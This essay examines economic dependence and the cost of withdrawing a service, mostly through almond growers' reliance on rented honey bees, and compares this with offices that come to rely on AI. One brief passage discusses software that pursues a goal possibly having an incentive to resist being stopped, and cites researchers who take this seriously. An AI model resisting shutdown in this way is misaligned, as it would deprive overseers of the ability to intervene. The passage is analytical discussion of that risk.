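# Economic dependence on autonomous services and the cost of withdrawing them, from honey bee pollination to AI

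## What does it mean to lose the ability to withdraw a provider?

A buyer depends on a service, in the everyday sense, when doing without it would be costly. Most almond varieties, for example, set nuts only if insects bring their flowers pollen from another variety, so growers rent hives of honey bees for the few weeks of bloom. A grower may legally send the hives away, but would then lose most of the crop.

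The grower can be compared with an insurance office that has handed its claims to an AI service. The office can cancel the subscription by email at the end of any month, but it would struggle to pay the next month's claims without the service. The clerks who once assessed claims by hand have retired or moved to other jobs, nobody has trained new ones, and the old manual describes software that the office no longer runs.

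Both cases are plausible illustrations in which the right to stop remains but the ability to use it has mostly gone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the same condition for organisations in general. An organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet still find it hard to intervene because it "lacks a workable alternative". They argue that what matters is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". They offer this as a conceptual point, without measurements, and add that people can avoid this outcome by keeping their skills and testing their fallback arrangements.

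The comparison between beehives and software is an analytic device. No established theory connects the two, and what happens in an orchard is not evidence of what will happen in an office. The orchard is useful because it shows, in a trade with a long written record, what it is like to rely on work that the buyer does not direct and cannot easily do. One difference is that the office staff once knew how to assess claims and forgot, while growers never knew how to do a bee's job. The loss of skill, which may turn out to be the larger part of dependence on AI, therefore has no real counterpart in pollination.

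### Providers, withdrawal and what it costs

A provider is whoever or whatever performs a service that others rely on. The term covers both the beekeeper who signs the contract and the bees that visit the flowers, and both the AI company and the model it runs. An autonomous provider works without step-by-step direction from the buyer, as a bee does when it moves from blossom to blossom. An AI service is autonomous to the extent that the buyer specifies the result and the software chooses the steps, which depends on the set-up. Sienicki and Sienicki treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, since the same model can answer single questions in one office and, in another, plan and act for long stretches with tools, memory and little supervision.

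Autonomy probably matters for dependence because directing work helps people remember how to do it. A manager who approves each step of a claim could assess one if necessary, but one who sees only the monthly totals may not be able to.

Withdrawal is a decision to stop using a service, made by the user or imposed by an authority such as a regulator. If the provider stops supplying the service, that is a cut-off. Both can cause the same loss of output, but the timing differs. A grower who plans to stop renting bees can do so after the bloom and have most of a year to arrange an alternative, while one whose beekeeper's colonies die in January can't choose when the service ends.

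The withdrawal cost is the output lost until a replacement works, plus the cost of putting the replacement in place. The lost output depends first on fallback capacity, the share of the work that people or other systems could take over at once. If the insurance office handles 1,000 claims a week and its remaining staff could manage 150, its fallback capacity is 15 percent, and 850 claims pile up every week until it has a substitute. A substitute is another way to get the same work done, at some cost and after some delay. The delay can matter more than the price, because even an excellent substitute for bees can't help this year's almond crop if it arrives a month late.

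The ability to withdraw is therefore a matter of degree. Baldwin (1980) points out in *Interdependence and power*, a study of what scholars mean by dependence, that people can always break off a relationship, but they stay in unpleasant ones because the likely alternative is worse. When we say a user has lost the ability to withdraw, we mean that withdrawal would now do more harm than the user would accept for the reasons at hand. The insurance office would put up with an AI service that occasionally misreads a form, but it might still drop one that leaked its clients' medical records, despite the chaos. As withdrawal becomes more harmful, users will tolerate more serious faults, which seems to me a better description of the danger than a sudden loss of the ability to leave.

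Baldwin distinguishes dependence of this kind from sensitivity. The price of caviar in the United States may move with prices abroad, but nobody would call America dependent on caviar. The stronger sense is also the older one, which he finds in a seventeenth-century remark about "depending upon forraign Countries for Hemps". He credits the economist Albert Hirschman with stating it most exactly. Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country's gain from trade and its dependence on trade are the same quantity, because the gain is what the country would lose if the trade stopped.

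A high withdrawal cost partly reflects how useful a service is, but it can also grow while the usefulness stays the same. Suppose the AI service assesses claims for 20 percent less than the clerks did. If the office cancels in the first week, while the clerks are still at their desks, it loses the 20 percent saving and suffers some inconvenience. Five years later the saving may be exactly the same, but if the office cancels then, it can't assess claims until it hires and trains people. The withdrawal cost has grown because the alternative has disappeared, and buyers don't see that increase on an invoice.

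### One seller, or the whole kind

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, a founding paper in the sociology of power, argues that one party depends more on another when it cares more about the goals the other helps it reach, and less when those goals are easier to reach outside the relationship. Dependence also rises with the cost of using the alternatives. A grower therefore depends less on any one beekeeper, who can be replaced by another, than on honey bees, which have far fewer substitutes.

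Dependence on a seller is reliance on one firm when other firms sell a similar service. Dependence on a kind of service is reliance on a type of input, such as honey bees or AI, whoever sells it. To test for the first, Baldwin asks whether someone within easy walking distance of ten drugstores would feel dependent on any one of them, and whether the answer would change if there were only one drugstore within fifty miles. The person with ten drugstores does not depend on any one druggist but may still need the medicine badly. Similarly, Baldwin notes that a country that grows richer through trade comes to depend on trade, though not necessarily on any particular partner or product.

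A grower who is unhappy with a beekeeper can, given some notice, rent hives from another, but honey bees themselves are mostly irreplaceable at the scale of a modern orchard. The insurance office may be in a similar position if several companies sell AI that can assess claims. It could switch companies by moving its data and adjusting its procedures, but still be unable to stop using AI.

A single beekeeper among many has little power over a grower, but a bad winter for bees everywhere hurts every grower at once. Similarly, competition between AI companies, or rules that make it easy to move data between them, would make the office less dependent on its current seller but no less dependent on AI. Reducing that second dependence would require people who can still do the work or a different type of system. If one company's model mishandles medical records, the office can solve the problem by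 switching to another company. Having other sellers doesn't help if all such models share the weakness or a regulator halts them all. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that protective arrangements that look separate may fail together when they rely on the same infrastructure or sources of information. Two AI suppliers renting the same data centre would be an example.

The line between a seller and a kind of provider is not always clear. Honey bees are one kind of pollinator, and AI is one kind of software. Whether a user is stuck depends on how broad a category they have to search to find something else that does the job.

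### A system that resists, and a society that cannot afford to stop it

Two different things can make it hard to switch off an AI system. The first is that the system itself may resist. Software that pursues a goal over many steps will often get further if nobody stops it, which could give it an incentive to avoid being stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki take this possibility seriously, but add that it does not follow that every capable AI must resist intervention.

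Growers and offices can lose the ability to withdraw a provider even if it does nothing to resist. They know how to remove it and are physically able to, but they cannot bear the consequences. Bees are a clear example because they do not try to keep their place in the orchard. A beekeeper can close up the hives and drive them away in a night. The hives stay only because people have already planted the trees and promised the crop.

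Even if engineers ensured that a system never resisted being shut down, it could be just as harmful to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki consider both problems in their account of intervention. People must be able to find, observe and interrupt the dangerous process, and have the authority to do so. The outcome also depends on how far important functions rely on the system and how much independent fallback capacity exists. The account doesn't weight these factors, so it doesn't show which one limits intervention in a given case.

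Dependence also creates opposition to withdrawal, because people who earn a living from a service, or just find life easier with it, have a reason to argue for keeping it. That argument is easiest to win while the danger is still uncertain.

### Butler's letter and Collingridge's dilemma

The worry that people cannot give up their machines is older than computers. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, who later worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. Butler argues, in a mock-solemn tone, that machines are evolving, that people breed and feed them, and that man will become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He ends by calling for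 the destruction of every machine, and says that any objection that this is impossible proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

In this passage, Butler treats people's inability to turn against the machines as proof that people serve them, even if the machines do not want anything. The argument is missing a step, because depending on something does not by itself mean being ruled by it. Butler gives a counterexample a few paragraphs earlier, when he observes that if all the animals in Great Britain except man died, and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful. Victorian Britain could not give up its livestock, but it was not ruled by them. Butler also says that the dependence is mutual, since machines need people to build and repair them.

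David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the problem its standard modern form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his example of the motor car. In 1908, changing the design and use of cars would have been simple, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everybody could see these problems, change had become hard. Collingridge's explanation is entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the first, so that altering it means altering them.

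Collingridge also used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Withdrawal cost is similar but covers only the case where the remedy is to stop. The insurance office fits his dilemma well, since it could have cancelled cheaply in exactly the weeks when it had no reason to. The orchard fits less well. Anyone who plants almonds knows from the start that the trees will need pollinating, so the grower's difficulty owes little to ignorance, and withdrawal can become expensive even when the dependence is foreseen.

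His advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little expense. That means keeping several options open and favouring many small units over a few large ones. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict a technology's harms cannot know how much flexibility to pay for, since the mistakes might be rare or trivial. Croy recommends including some correctable options among those people develop, without requiring every technology to be correctable.

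Collingridge would reply that one can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system alone, without forecasting what will go wrong. For withdrawal, he is at least half right. The insurance office can find out this week how many claims its staff could handle without the AI service, and it doesn't have to guess what fault might one day make that number matter. But it can't find out this way how much it should pay to keep the number from falling, so Croy's objection still holds on that point.

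## How is honey bee pollination priced, and has dependence given beekeepers power?

The almond trade should show whether dependence on a kind of service gives power to the people who sell it, because beekeepers know how badly almond growers need bees. Economists have collected data on fees, contracts and colony numbers for long enough to check.

### What a grower rents

The grower rents hives, each holding one colony. *Honey Bee Pollination Markets and the Internalization of Reciprocal Benefits* (Rucker, Thurman and Burgett, 2012) describes a typical delivery, in which a tractor-trailer brings 400 to 500 hives, each with a queen and 15,000 to 30,000 workers. The truck travels at night, when bees don't fly, with nets over the hives. Forklifts spread the hives through the nut orchard. When the bloom ends, after about three weeks, the beekeeper drives the hives to the next job and keeps any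 honey.

Beekeepers from Oregon and Washington start the year in February in California's almond orchards. They then take their hives home to pollinate apples, pears and cherries, and many go on to berries, vegetable seed and squash. By summer the bees are making honey, some as far away as Montana, and in winter the beekeepers truck them south again. The average beekeeper from these two states works 5.5 crops in 6.8 counties each year.

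Colonies are naturally at their smallest in February, so a hive count is a poor measure of what the grower is buying, and contracts often set a minimum colony strength. An inspector opens some of the hives and counts the "active frames", which are removable combs with bees covering at least three quarters of both sides. Brittney Goodrich, an agricultural economist, surveyed 114 almond growers in 2015 and describes the results in a collection that Ferrier (2019) introduces in *Theme Overview*. About 78 percent of the growers required a minimum average, most commonly eight frames per hive. Growers who required more than eight paid an average of $179 a hive, while those who set no standard paid $165. In 1973 the usual standard was four frames, so part of the long rise in almond pollination fees has paid for more bees per hive.

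### Meade's orchard and Cheung's contracts

For a long time, honey bee pollination was economists' favourite example of a missing market. In 1952 the British economist James Meade wrote about apple growers and beekeepers who help each other without payment. The blossom feeds the bees, and the bees fertilise the blossom. Economists call such an unpriced benefit or harm to others an externality. Meade and others inferred that there would be too few apples and too few bees, since neither producer earned anything from the benefit they gave the other.

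According to Rucker and colleagues, Steven Cheung's 1973 paper used 1971 records from eight beekeepers in Washington state to show that growers and beekeepers had been pricing these benefits all along. Growers paid for pollination, and they paid less when their crop gave the beekeeper valuable honey. The trade was so ordinary that farmers could find pollination services in the yellow pages. The sample was tiny, and some of Cheung's statistical tests used only four beekeepers, but a few real contracts were enough to refute the claim that growers and beekeepers made none.

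Cheung's finding is better evidence about externalities than about dependence. A contract shows that two sides can bargain, but not how badly either needed the deal. To judge that need, we have to know what determines the fee.

### The bee wage

Rucker and colleagues begin with an imaginary firm that owns both the fruit and the honey, and hires bees at a market wage of *w* dollars per hive. With *b* hives on each acre, its profit per acre is

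profit = (price of honey × *H*(*b*)) + (price of fruit × *F*(*b*)) − *w* × *b*

where *H*(*b*) and *F*(*b*) are the amounts of honey and fruit that an acre yields. The firm adds hives until one more would bring in just enough extra honey and fruit to cover its wage. In the real trade the farmer owns the fruit and the beekeeper owns the honey, so the beekeeper collects part of the wage in honey and the rest in cash:

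fee = *w* − (price of honey × honey per hive)

Suppose the bee wage for a spring placement is $60. Cherries yield no honey to sell, so the cherry grower pays the full $60. A field of clover yields ten pounds of honey worth $2 a pound, so its owner pays $40. Neither can pay less, because the beekeeper would take the hives to the other. If a new parasite adds $7 to the cost of each placement, the fees rise to $67 and $47. If the price of cherries doubles and the grower still wants the same number of hives, the fee stays the same, because the beekeeper's costs and other opportunities haven't changed.

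The model therefore predicts lower fees for crops that yield more honey. If growers also put a fixed number of hives on each acre, fees should rise with beekeepers' costs and with the total acreage that needs bees, but should not depend on crop prices. Rucker and colleagues tested these predictions on a yearly survey of beekeepers in Oregon and Washington, which gave them 252 average fees for 12 crops between 1987 and 2009.

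Honey lowered pollination fees by about as much as one would expect. Growers of honey-yielding crops paid roughly $17 less per hive, in 2009 dollars, than growers of other crops apart from almonds. Fees also rose with beekeepers' costs. The Varroa mite, a parasite that weakens and kills colonies, began causing heavy losses in the region in 1991, and fees then rose by about $6 per rental. Treating a colony cost about $18 a year, and beekeepers rented out each colony 2.5 times a year on average, so treatment cost $7.20 per rental. People in the trade thought it lucky that fees had risen by about the right amount, but Rucker and colleagues attributed the rise to competition.

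The evidence on acreage is less clear. Almond pollination fees rose along with almond acreage, but diesel prices rose at the same time, and a few years of data can't separate the two effects very well. When the analysis includes both, diesel prices explain almond fees and acreage explains the fees for all other crops.

The result on crop prices is the most useful evidence on whether beekeepers have power. A beekeeper who could exploit a grower's need would presumably charge more when the crop was expected to sell for more. For the 11 crops other than almonds, fees hardly rise with the expected crop price. Even at the top of the estimate's margin of error, doubling the crop price would add only about $2 to the fee. The almond estimate also shows no clear effect, but it is much less precise because it comes from just 17 yearly averages. In the simplest specification, its margin of error includes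 a rise of about $18 a hive if almond prices doubled. The evidence against exploitation is therefore strong for cherries but only fair for almonds, where dependence is greatest.

### Why growers keep renting two hives an acre

The last three predictions assume that growers don't adjust the number of hives to the price. Rucker and colleagues checked this with 180 yearly averages of hives per acre. The number varied a good deal by crop, with almonds and blueberries at about two hives per acre and squash at less than one. But they couldn't explain the changes from year to year with any factor they tried, including crop prices, honey prices, almond acreage and outbreaks of bee disease. They estimate that growers' response to the bee wage, if there is any, is less than a tenth as large as beekeepers'.

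One reason is that pollination is cheap for most farms. In the researchers' example, an apple grower spends about $60 an acre on bees and sells $3,600 worth of apples, so bees take only 1.7 percent of revenue, too little to merit much thought. The other reason is habit, reinforced by farm advisers who recommend a number of hives per acre. The researchers had never seen an adviser make that number depend on price.

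The low price of pollination explains growers' behavior less well for almonds. *Buzzing Toward Sustainability*, by Yeh, Brown and Goodrich, cites a 2024 budget for a Californian orchard in which pollination costs $420 an acre, or 11 percent of the grower's variable costs. In the paper's budgets for other crops, the share is usually below 4 percent. Goodrich reports that many people in the industry blame the habit of renting two colonies per acre on federal crop insurance, which until 2013 required that number regardless of the colonies' strength.

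A grower who buys the same number of hives after the fee has more than doubled shows how costly it would be to go without them. Yeh and colleagues value the 2023 almond crop at about $3.9 billion, and their figures imply that almond growers paid about $336 million for pollination that year, or about nine cents for each dollar of nuts. For most growers, the withdrawal cost would be the greater part of the crop, which is several times the price of pollination.

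A single seller of all the country's bees would raise the fee to capture that gap. If growers rent the same number of hives at $200 as at $150, a monopolist loses no rentals by charging $200, and will keep raising the fee at least until some growers rent fewer. Growers had not reached that point, which suggests that beekeepers were unable to set prices together. Growers' insensitivity to price is thus evidence that they depend heavily on bees and that beekeepers have little power over the fee.

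### How many beekeepers are there?

American honey bee colonies are spread across many beekeeping operations, so almond growers probably don't depend on a few large providers. The best breakdown by size is in *Economic Effects and Responses to Changes in Honey Bee Health* (Ferrier, Rucker and colleagues, 2018), although it comes from the 2007 farm census. Beekeepers with 2,000 or more colonies held half of all American colonies and averaged 4,095 each. Those with 300 to 1,999 colonies held another 37.7 percent and averaged 762. If the national total was near the 2.8 million colonies of later years, there were roughly 340 large operations and 1,400 medium ones.

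The newest census, the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *2022 Census of Agriculture*, gives a much larger but less useful count of 73,496 farms with 3.8 million colonies. Its national table doesn't sort the farms by size. Hobbyists make up about 95 percent of beekeepers but manage only 7 percent of colonies, according to Bee Culture's *USDA NASS 2022 Ag Census Sparks Debate Over Honey Bee Population Reporting*. The magazine adds that the census also surveys farms that only host somebody else's hives. Since hives move between hosts during the year, the colony total may count some of them more than once.

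Almond growers probably have hundreds or low thousands of significant sellers to choose from. Commercial beekeeping is concentrated in that hobbyists play no significant part, but no single operation is close to indispensable. The businesses in a recent contract survey averaged 5,700 colonies, according to the University of Illinois College of ACES's *Honey bees in demand*. A business of that size could supply about 0.3 percent of the roughly two million hives needed for the almond bloom.

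The brokers who match growers to beekeepers might hold the power instead. In the survey that Goodrich reports in Ferrier's collection, 47 percent of growers used a broker, nearly always alongside a beekeeper they dealt with directly. A third of the growers who used a broker didn't know how many beekeepers supplied the hives in their own orchard. A broker takes between $2 and $20 per colony, guarantees the quality of the hives, and can usually find replacements when a beekeeper can't supply enough. The Almond Board of California lists more than 40 brokers, but the survey did not measure how many hives each one handles, so a few could account for a large share.

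Growers are free to shop around but seldom do. Almost 80 percent had worked with the same beekeeper or broker for at least four seasons, and about as many said they mainly looked for an existing relationship. Many of these agreements are verbal, and some people take offence at being asked for a written contract. Growers aren't locked in, since 56 percent used two or more beekeepers, but they have good reason to be loyal. A grower can't easily tell in October how strong a colony will be in February, so a beekeeper who has delivered strong hives for years is a safer choice than an unfamiliar one with a lower price.

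Even so, a single problem can hit many of these sellers at once. Florida and Georgia held about 15 percent of the country's colonies in October 2023, according to West Coast Nut's *Economic Outlook and Other Considerations for the 2025 Almond Pollination Season*, and a year later two major hurricanes hit the region within weeks of each other. Mites and viruses affect colonies over a wider area than hurricanes do.

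### The price jump of 2004 to 2006

Almond fees reported by beekeepers from Oregon and Washington rose from about $66 a colony in 2004 to almost $157 in 2006, in 2009 dollars. Fees for other crops did not rise in the same way. Rucker and colleagues point out that Colony Collapse Disorder, the mysterious emptying of hives that alarmed the public soon afterwards, came too late to explain the increase. Beekeepers first reported the disorder in the autumn of 2006, so it could not have affected fees before the spring of 2007.

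Growing demand from almond growers is the more likely explanation. They used less than 5 percent of American colonies before the mid-1960s, about 15 percent by the late 1970s and around 60 percent by the time of the study. California had long had too few colonies, and by the late 1970s Oregon and Washington could not make up the shortfall, so hives had to come from further and further away. Shipping a hive from the eastern states can cost a quarter of the fee. A Florida beekeeper may also have to give up honey that the bees could have made at home in February.

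In a competitive market, the fee has to be high enough to bring in the last hive growers need. If that hive comes from Florida, a beekeeper next door to the orchard is paid the same fee as the one from Florida. The local beekeeper makes a large profit because hives are scarce and theirs are close by, without having made any threats.

After allowing for diesel, acreage and the other factors, the authors still find an unexplained rise in fees of between $33 and $52 a hive after 2004. They mention unusually heavy bee deaths in California in the winter of 2004–05 as one possible cause. Expectations of further planting may also have contributed. The data also can't rule out that beekeepers suddenly discovered they could ask for more.

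### Colony Collapse Disorder

In October 2006 a Pennsylvania beekeeper named David Hackenberg took almost 3,000 colonies to Florida for the winter. By mid-November two thirds of the hives were practically empty. The queens, young and food were still there, but the workers had vanished without leaving bodies. Other beekeepers soon reported the same thing. Average winter losses rose from about 15 percent of colonies to nearly 30 percent in the following years. In 2007 the US secretary of agriculture warned of $15 billion in direct crop losses.

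Those losses did not occur. Rucker and colleagues find that almond fees from 2007 onwards were $15 to $25 higher than the other factors they considered would predict, which the disorder could plausibly explain. For other crops, the corresponding rise was under a dollar. Altschuler, Goodrich and Janzen (2026) report in *The High Cost of Honey Bee Colony Losses* that the number of colonies grew from 2.34 million in 2008 to 2.83 million in 2018.

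The number of colonies can grow even when they die at twice the old rate, because beekeepers make new ones. They usually do this by splitting a healthy hive, which means moving about half its bees and young into an empty hive and adding a new queen. Rucker, Thurman and Burgett, writing in Ferrier's collection, say that this takes an experienced person about 20 minutes, that a queen bought in bulk costs about $18, and that both hives are at full strength about six weeks later. A beekeeper who loses 300 of 1,000 colonies can therefore replace them with 300 splits, for $5,400 in queens and 100 hours of work, so losses of this size are far from enough to end almond production.

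### The winter of 2024–25

The most recent shock was much larger. Commercial beekeepers lost an average of 62 percent of their colonies in the 2024–25 season, and Yeh and colleagues give an early estimate of about 1.6 million colonies lost. The Texas Tribune's *A surge in bee deaths is hurting Texas beekeepers* (2025) describes a beekeeper named Hollmann, who brought 6,750 colonies to Texas in the autumn and could send only about 1,800 to almond orchards. Wheeler-Dykes reports in *Honeybee Health* that growers and beekeepers often scrambled to find hives.

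The average almond fee was about $181 in 2024, according to The Packer's *Bees More Valuable for Pollination Than for Honey*. In 2025 it rose by 15 percent to $209, according to RFD-TV's *Pollination Costs Shift Across Crop Regions in 2025*. If a shortage of bees gave beekeepers great power over growers, the fee would probably have risen by much more than $28.

Part of the explanation is that the two percentages measure different things. The 62 percent is the share of colonies that died over a season. Beekeepers were also splitting hives and buying new ones during that season, so the figure does not mean that 62 percent fewer bees turned up in February. Altschuler and colleagues show that, in government figures for earlier years, beekeepers consistently added or renovated more colonies each year than they lost.

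Beekeepers can rebuild only so fast, though, and the losses of 2024–25 came close to that limit. A beekeeper left with 380 colonies out of 1,000 can split each one in two, but that gives only 760. A second round of splitting takes about six more weeks. If a beekeeper finds a colony dead in mid-January, the bloom is only a month away, which is too little time for even one round.

Contracts also explain some of the calm. Growers and beekeepers settle many agreements well before the bloom, but Beekman (2026) writes in *2026 Honey Bee Update* that it is often impossible to know how the bees have wintered until a few weeks before the work begins. So a good part of the $209 average probably reflects deals made before anyone knew how many bees had died. A grower still looking for hives in late January may have paid much more than the average. The contracts also couldn't replace the dead bees. RFD-TV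 reports that the total value of almond pollination rose by only 5 percent while the fee rose by 15 percent, which would mean that growers paid for about 9 percent fewer hives than the year before.

Competition also limited what beekeepers could charge. Those whose colonies survived wanted to rent them out, and most had no better use for them in February. A beekeeper who demanded double the fee would have needed several hundred others to do the same.

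Beekeepers benefit from a shortage only if they still have bees to rent out. Hollmann's missing colonies could have earned him close to $1 million at $200 each, and a 15 percent rise in fees for his remaining 1,800 did not come close to covering that loss. Goodrich estimates that a 10 percent increase in winter mortality cuts a commercial beekeeper's revenue from almond pollination by about 15 percent, because the surviving colonies also tend to be weak and earn lower fees.

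Colony losses across all beekeepers fell to 39.9 percent in the year to April 2026, from a record 55.6 percent the year before, according to Fertilizer Daily's *Record bee losses expose the rising cost of keeping U.S. crops pollinated* (2026). Colony numbers rose in the first half of 2026, according to government figures reported in St. James's *Honey Bee Colonies Rise Despite Persistent Health Pressure* (2026).

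### Beekeepers need the almonds too

A beekeeper quoted in Valley Voice's *Beekeepers assess this year's colony health* (2026) said that keeping a hive costs about $350 a year, while almond growers pay about $200 to rent one. The comparison is a little unfair to the growers, since the fee covers only a few weeks, but beekeepers still have to earn the remaining $150 elsewhere. Honey has become an unreliable source of income, and beekeepers complain that cheap imports hold its price down. Pollination fees for other crops averaged $66 in 2024.

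Altschuler and colleagues estimate that beekeepers spent $161 million on adding and renovating colonies in 2024, or 27 percent of their revenue. The estimate is rough. It assumes that replacing a colony costs $97 and renovating one costs $33, and it leaves out sugar syrup, protein patties and mite treatments. Steady colony numbers can make the system look healthier than it is, because growers see two million hives arrive each February but don't see what beekeepers spend to replace the dead ones.

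Beekeepers have meanwhile come to depend on almond money. Pollination brought in 11 percent of their revenue in 1988 and 41 percent in 2016, when almonds alone accounted for a third of all revenue, according to Ferrier and colleagues. Since 2022 pollination has earned more than honey. The almond bloom is now the most important source of income for commercial beekeepers, according to farmdoc daily, an agricultural economics site at the University of Illinois.

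Beekman, who sits on the board of the California State Beekeepers Association, reports that the number of colonies entering California has gradually fallen over five years, and he blames rising costs, stressed colonies and people leaving the trade. He has an interest in reporting a decline, but the counts come from state border stations. Weaker demand may explain some of it, since growers have pulled out unprofitable orchards and planted more self-pollinating trees. Either way, the decline suggests that beekeepers are not making easy money from growers who depend on them, since high profits ought to bring more hives to California, at least as far as the shortage of summer pasture allows.

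### Scarcity or hold-up?

Hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner who has already made investments that are worth little without you. For example, a beekeeper might agree to $200 a hive in October, then ask for $300 in February, when the buds are about to open. The grower would probably pay, because trees that took years to raise are worth very little that month without bees. At two hives an acre, the increase is $200 an acre, which is small compared with the value of the crop.

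Beekeepers have a real opportunity to exploit growers' dependence, but they seem rarely to take it. A beekeeper who tried would lose a customer of perhaps ten years and, in a trade that relies on handshake agreements, some reputation. The grower might find other hives through a broker. The threat to withhold hives would also be partly a bluff, because the beekeeper has already fed the colonies through the winter and trucked them to a valley where almonds are nearly the only work available in February. Honey sales would not replace the lost fee, since bees make no surplus honey on almonds and almond honey is bitter.

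Growers also have some leverage, because a beekeeper can't take back pollination once the petals have dropped. Shaw (2026), in *U.S. beekeepers grapple with delayed pay from AI hive company*, reports that in September 2026 beekeepers across the United States were still waiting for Beewise, a Californian technology start-up, to pay them hundreds of thousands of dollars for pollination work. One of them, in Colorado, had done the work in March.

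On this evidence, growers mostly pay for the scarcity of bees. Fees follow the cost of bringing enough live bees to California in February, with no clear tendency to follow the value of the almonds. The possible exceptions are the unexplained part of the 2004–06 jump in fees and the rush for hives in January 2025, when beekeepers with spare hives could have set their own price.

Almond growers still can hardly do without bees, but the large number of beekeepers protects them. They now pay nine cents per dollar of crop for pollination. If a few brokers came to control most of the hives, growers could lose that protection even if they needed no more bees than they do now. A seller with no rivals would have little reason to keep the price that low. By contrast, an insurance office that buys its claims service from one of a few AI companies already doesn't have hundreds of other sellers to turn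 to.

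## What happened to the alternatives to rented honey bees?

Insects that growers didn't rent used to carry at least some of the pollen from tree to tree. Some were wild, such as bumblebees, flies and bees that nest alone. Others were feral honey bees, which descend from escaped colonies and live in places like hollow trees.

Rucker and colleagues give two reasons why American farmers can no longer count on wild insects to pollinate their crops. First, farms grew large and planted a single crop over wide areas, which made the insects living around the edges less reliable. A bee that nests in a hedge may never reach the middle of a big orchard, and it can find food there for only a few weeks a year. Second, Varroa and tracheal mites devastated feral honey bees in the mid-to-late 1980s. Feral colonies have slowly recovered since then, but there are no good data on how much.

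### Demand outgrew the local hives

The mites arrived too late to explain why almond growers import bees. Rucker and colleagues estimated when California ran short by multiplying the bearing acreage by 2.1 hives per acre and comparing the result with 90 percent of the state's colonies, their guess at how many were for hire. Almonds needed more colonies than that by about 1973. When the researchers added the colonies of Oregon and Washington, the shortage began around 1977, roughly a decade before the mites arrived.

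The almond growers' share of American colonies kept rising after 2012, when it was about 60 percent. Champetier, Lee and Sumner (2019), in *Are the Almond and Beekeeping Industries Gaining Independence?*, put the share at 76 percent for 2018, when 1.1 million acres at two hives each needed 2.2 million of the country's 2.9 million colonies. California had 418,000 bearing acres in 1995 and about 1.38 million in 2023, according to USDA NASS's *2022 California Almond Acreage Report* (2023), so most of today's acreage came into production after the mites had arrived and never had many feral bees to pollinate it.

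Growth on this scale can make a fallback inadequate even if its capacity doesn't shrink. If wild insects could pollinate 50,000 acres of almonds, they would have covered half the crop when there were 100,000 acres, but would cover less than 4 percent of it today. Similarly, if an AI service let an insurance office take on ten times as many claims, its clerks could handle only a small share of them without the service, even if the office had dismissed none of its clerks.

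By 2025 the standard two hives an acre had become hard to supply. West Coast Nut estimated that the bloom that year needed 2.8 million colonies, but the whole country had only 2.7 million in January 2024. Some orchards presumably used fewer hives. Federal crop insurance accepts 12 active frames an acre as a guideline, or 1.5 hives of eight frames, so a grower who usually rents two such hives an acre could rent a quarter fewer and stay insured. A grower of conventional trees who rented none would probably lose the crop and receive no insurance payment, because the policy doesn't cover losses caused by too few bees.

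### Did renting speed up the loss?

Feral honey bees are the clearest example of an alternative lost to an outside cause. Beekeepers could protect their own colonies from the mites by paying for treatment, but nobody treated the feral colonies. As a result, much of the free pollination disappeared, while paid pollination remained available at a higher price.

The decline of wild insects is harder to classify, because nobody set out to give them up. Rucker and colleagues describe rented hives as a readily available and fairly cheap substitute for wild pollinators. A grower who can have two hives delivered for every acre has little reason to leave land unplanted for insects, and planting almonds across whole districts would have been reckless without rented hives. Renting probably sped up the loss by making it affordable to farm without wild insects.

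Rented hives may also have harmed other bees directly. Trucks bring most of the country's colonies together every February and then scatter them again, which makes it easy for mites and viruses to spread. Some of these would presumably have reached feral colonies anyway, since bees also carry them between nearby colonies. Infections can also pass between honey bees and wild bees that visit the same flowers. It is uncertain how much of the decline this explains, and the lack of good data on feral colonies makes it harder to find out.

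Competition for food is the other likely way that honey bees harm wild bees. According to an article in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, beekeepers compete intensely for places to put their hives after the almond bloom. In North Dakota, where many of the hives spend the summer, honey production fell from over 80 pounds a hive in 2001 to about 70 in 2018, partly because of crowding, according to the article. Bought feed rose from 1 percent of Californian beekeepers' costs in 1976 to 10 percent in 2018. These figures cover only honey bees, but if honey bees are running short of flowers, the wild bees that share those flowers may be too.

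For most of a century, growers and breeders also neglected the alternative of an almond tree that doesn't need bees. According to UC Davis, after researchers at its experiment station showed that almond trees need pollen from another variety, most breeding went into varieties that could supply pollen to Nonpareil, the dominant Californian almond. A tree that doesn't need bees was plausible, because many traditional Spanish varieties depend much less on insects, as Champetier and colleagues point out.

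Cheap pollination probably helped keep things that way. In the sample budgets that Champetier and colleagues collected, bees made up 6 to 8 percent of an almond grower's operating costs between 1998 and 2003. After the jump in fees, that share had reached 20 percent by 2016. Growers had begun planting self-fertile trees in earnest from about 2010. The timing suggests that growers respond to the cost of dependence once it appears on their bills, although they also couldn't plant the new trees until those became available.

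### Other insects

Growers don't have to pay for wild pollinators, but almonds are poorly suited to them. The trees bloom in February, when few insects besides honey bees are active, and Champetier and colleagues conclude that growers cannot rely on wild pollinators over areas as large as the almond orchards. More than 20 organisations have joined a California coalition that promotes pollinator habitat on farmland. Planting flowers and hedges should help at the edges of an orchard, but it takes land and several years and doesn't guarantee a yield.

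The blue orchard bee, a native bee that nests alone, looked more promising. Growers can manage it successfully in cherry and apple orchards, and researchers put a lot of work into adapting it to almonds, by itself and alongside honey bees. But Champetier and colleagues judged in 2019 that it was still not cost-effective, and that after a decade of searching for alternatives, honey bees were the only pollinator in widespread commercial use on almonds.

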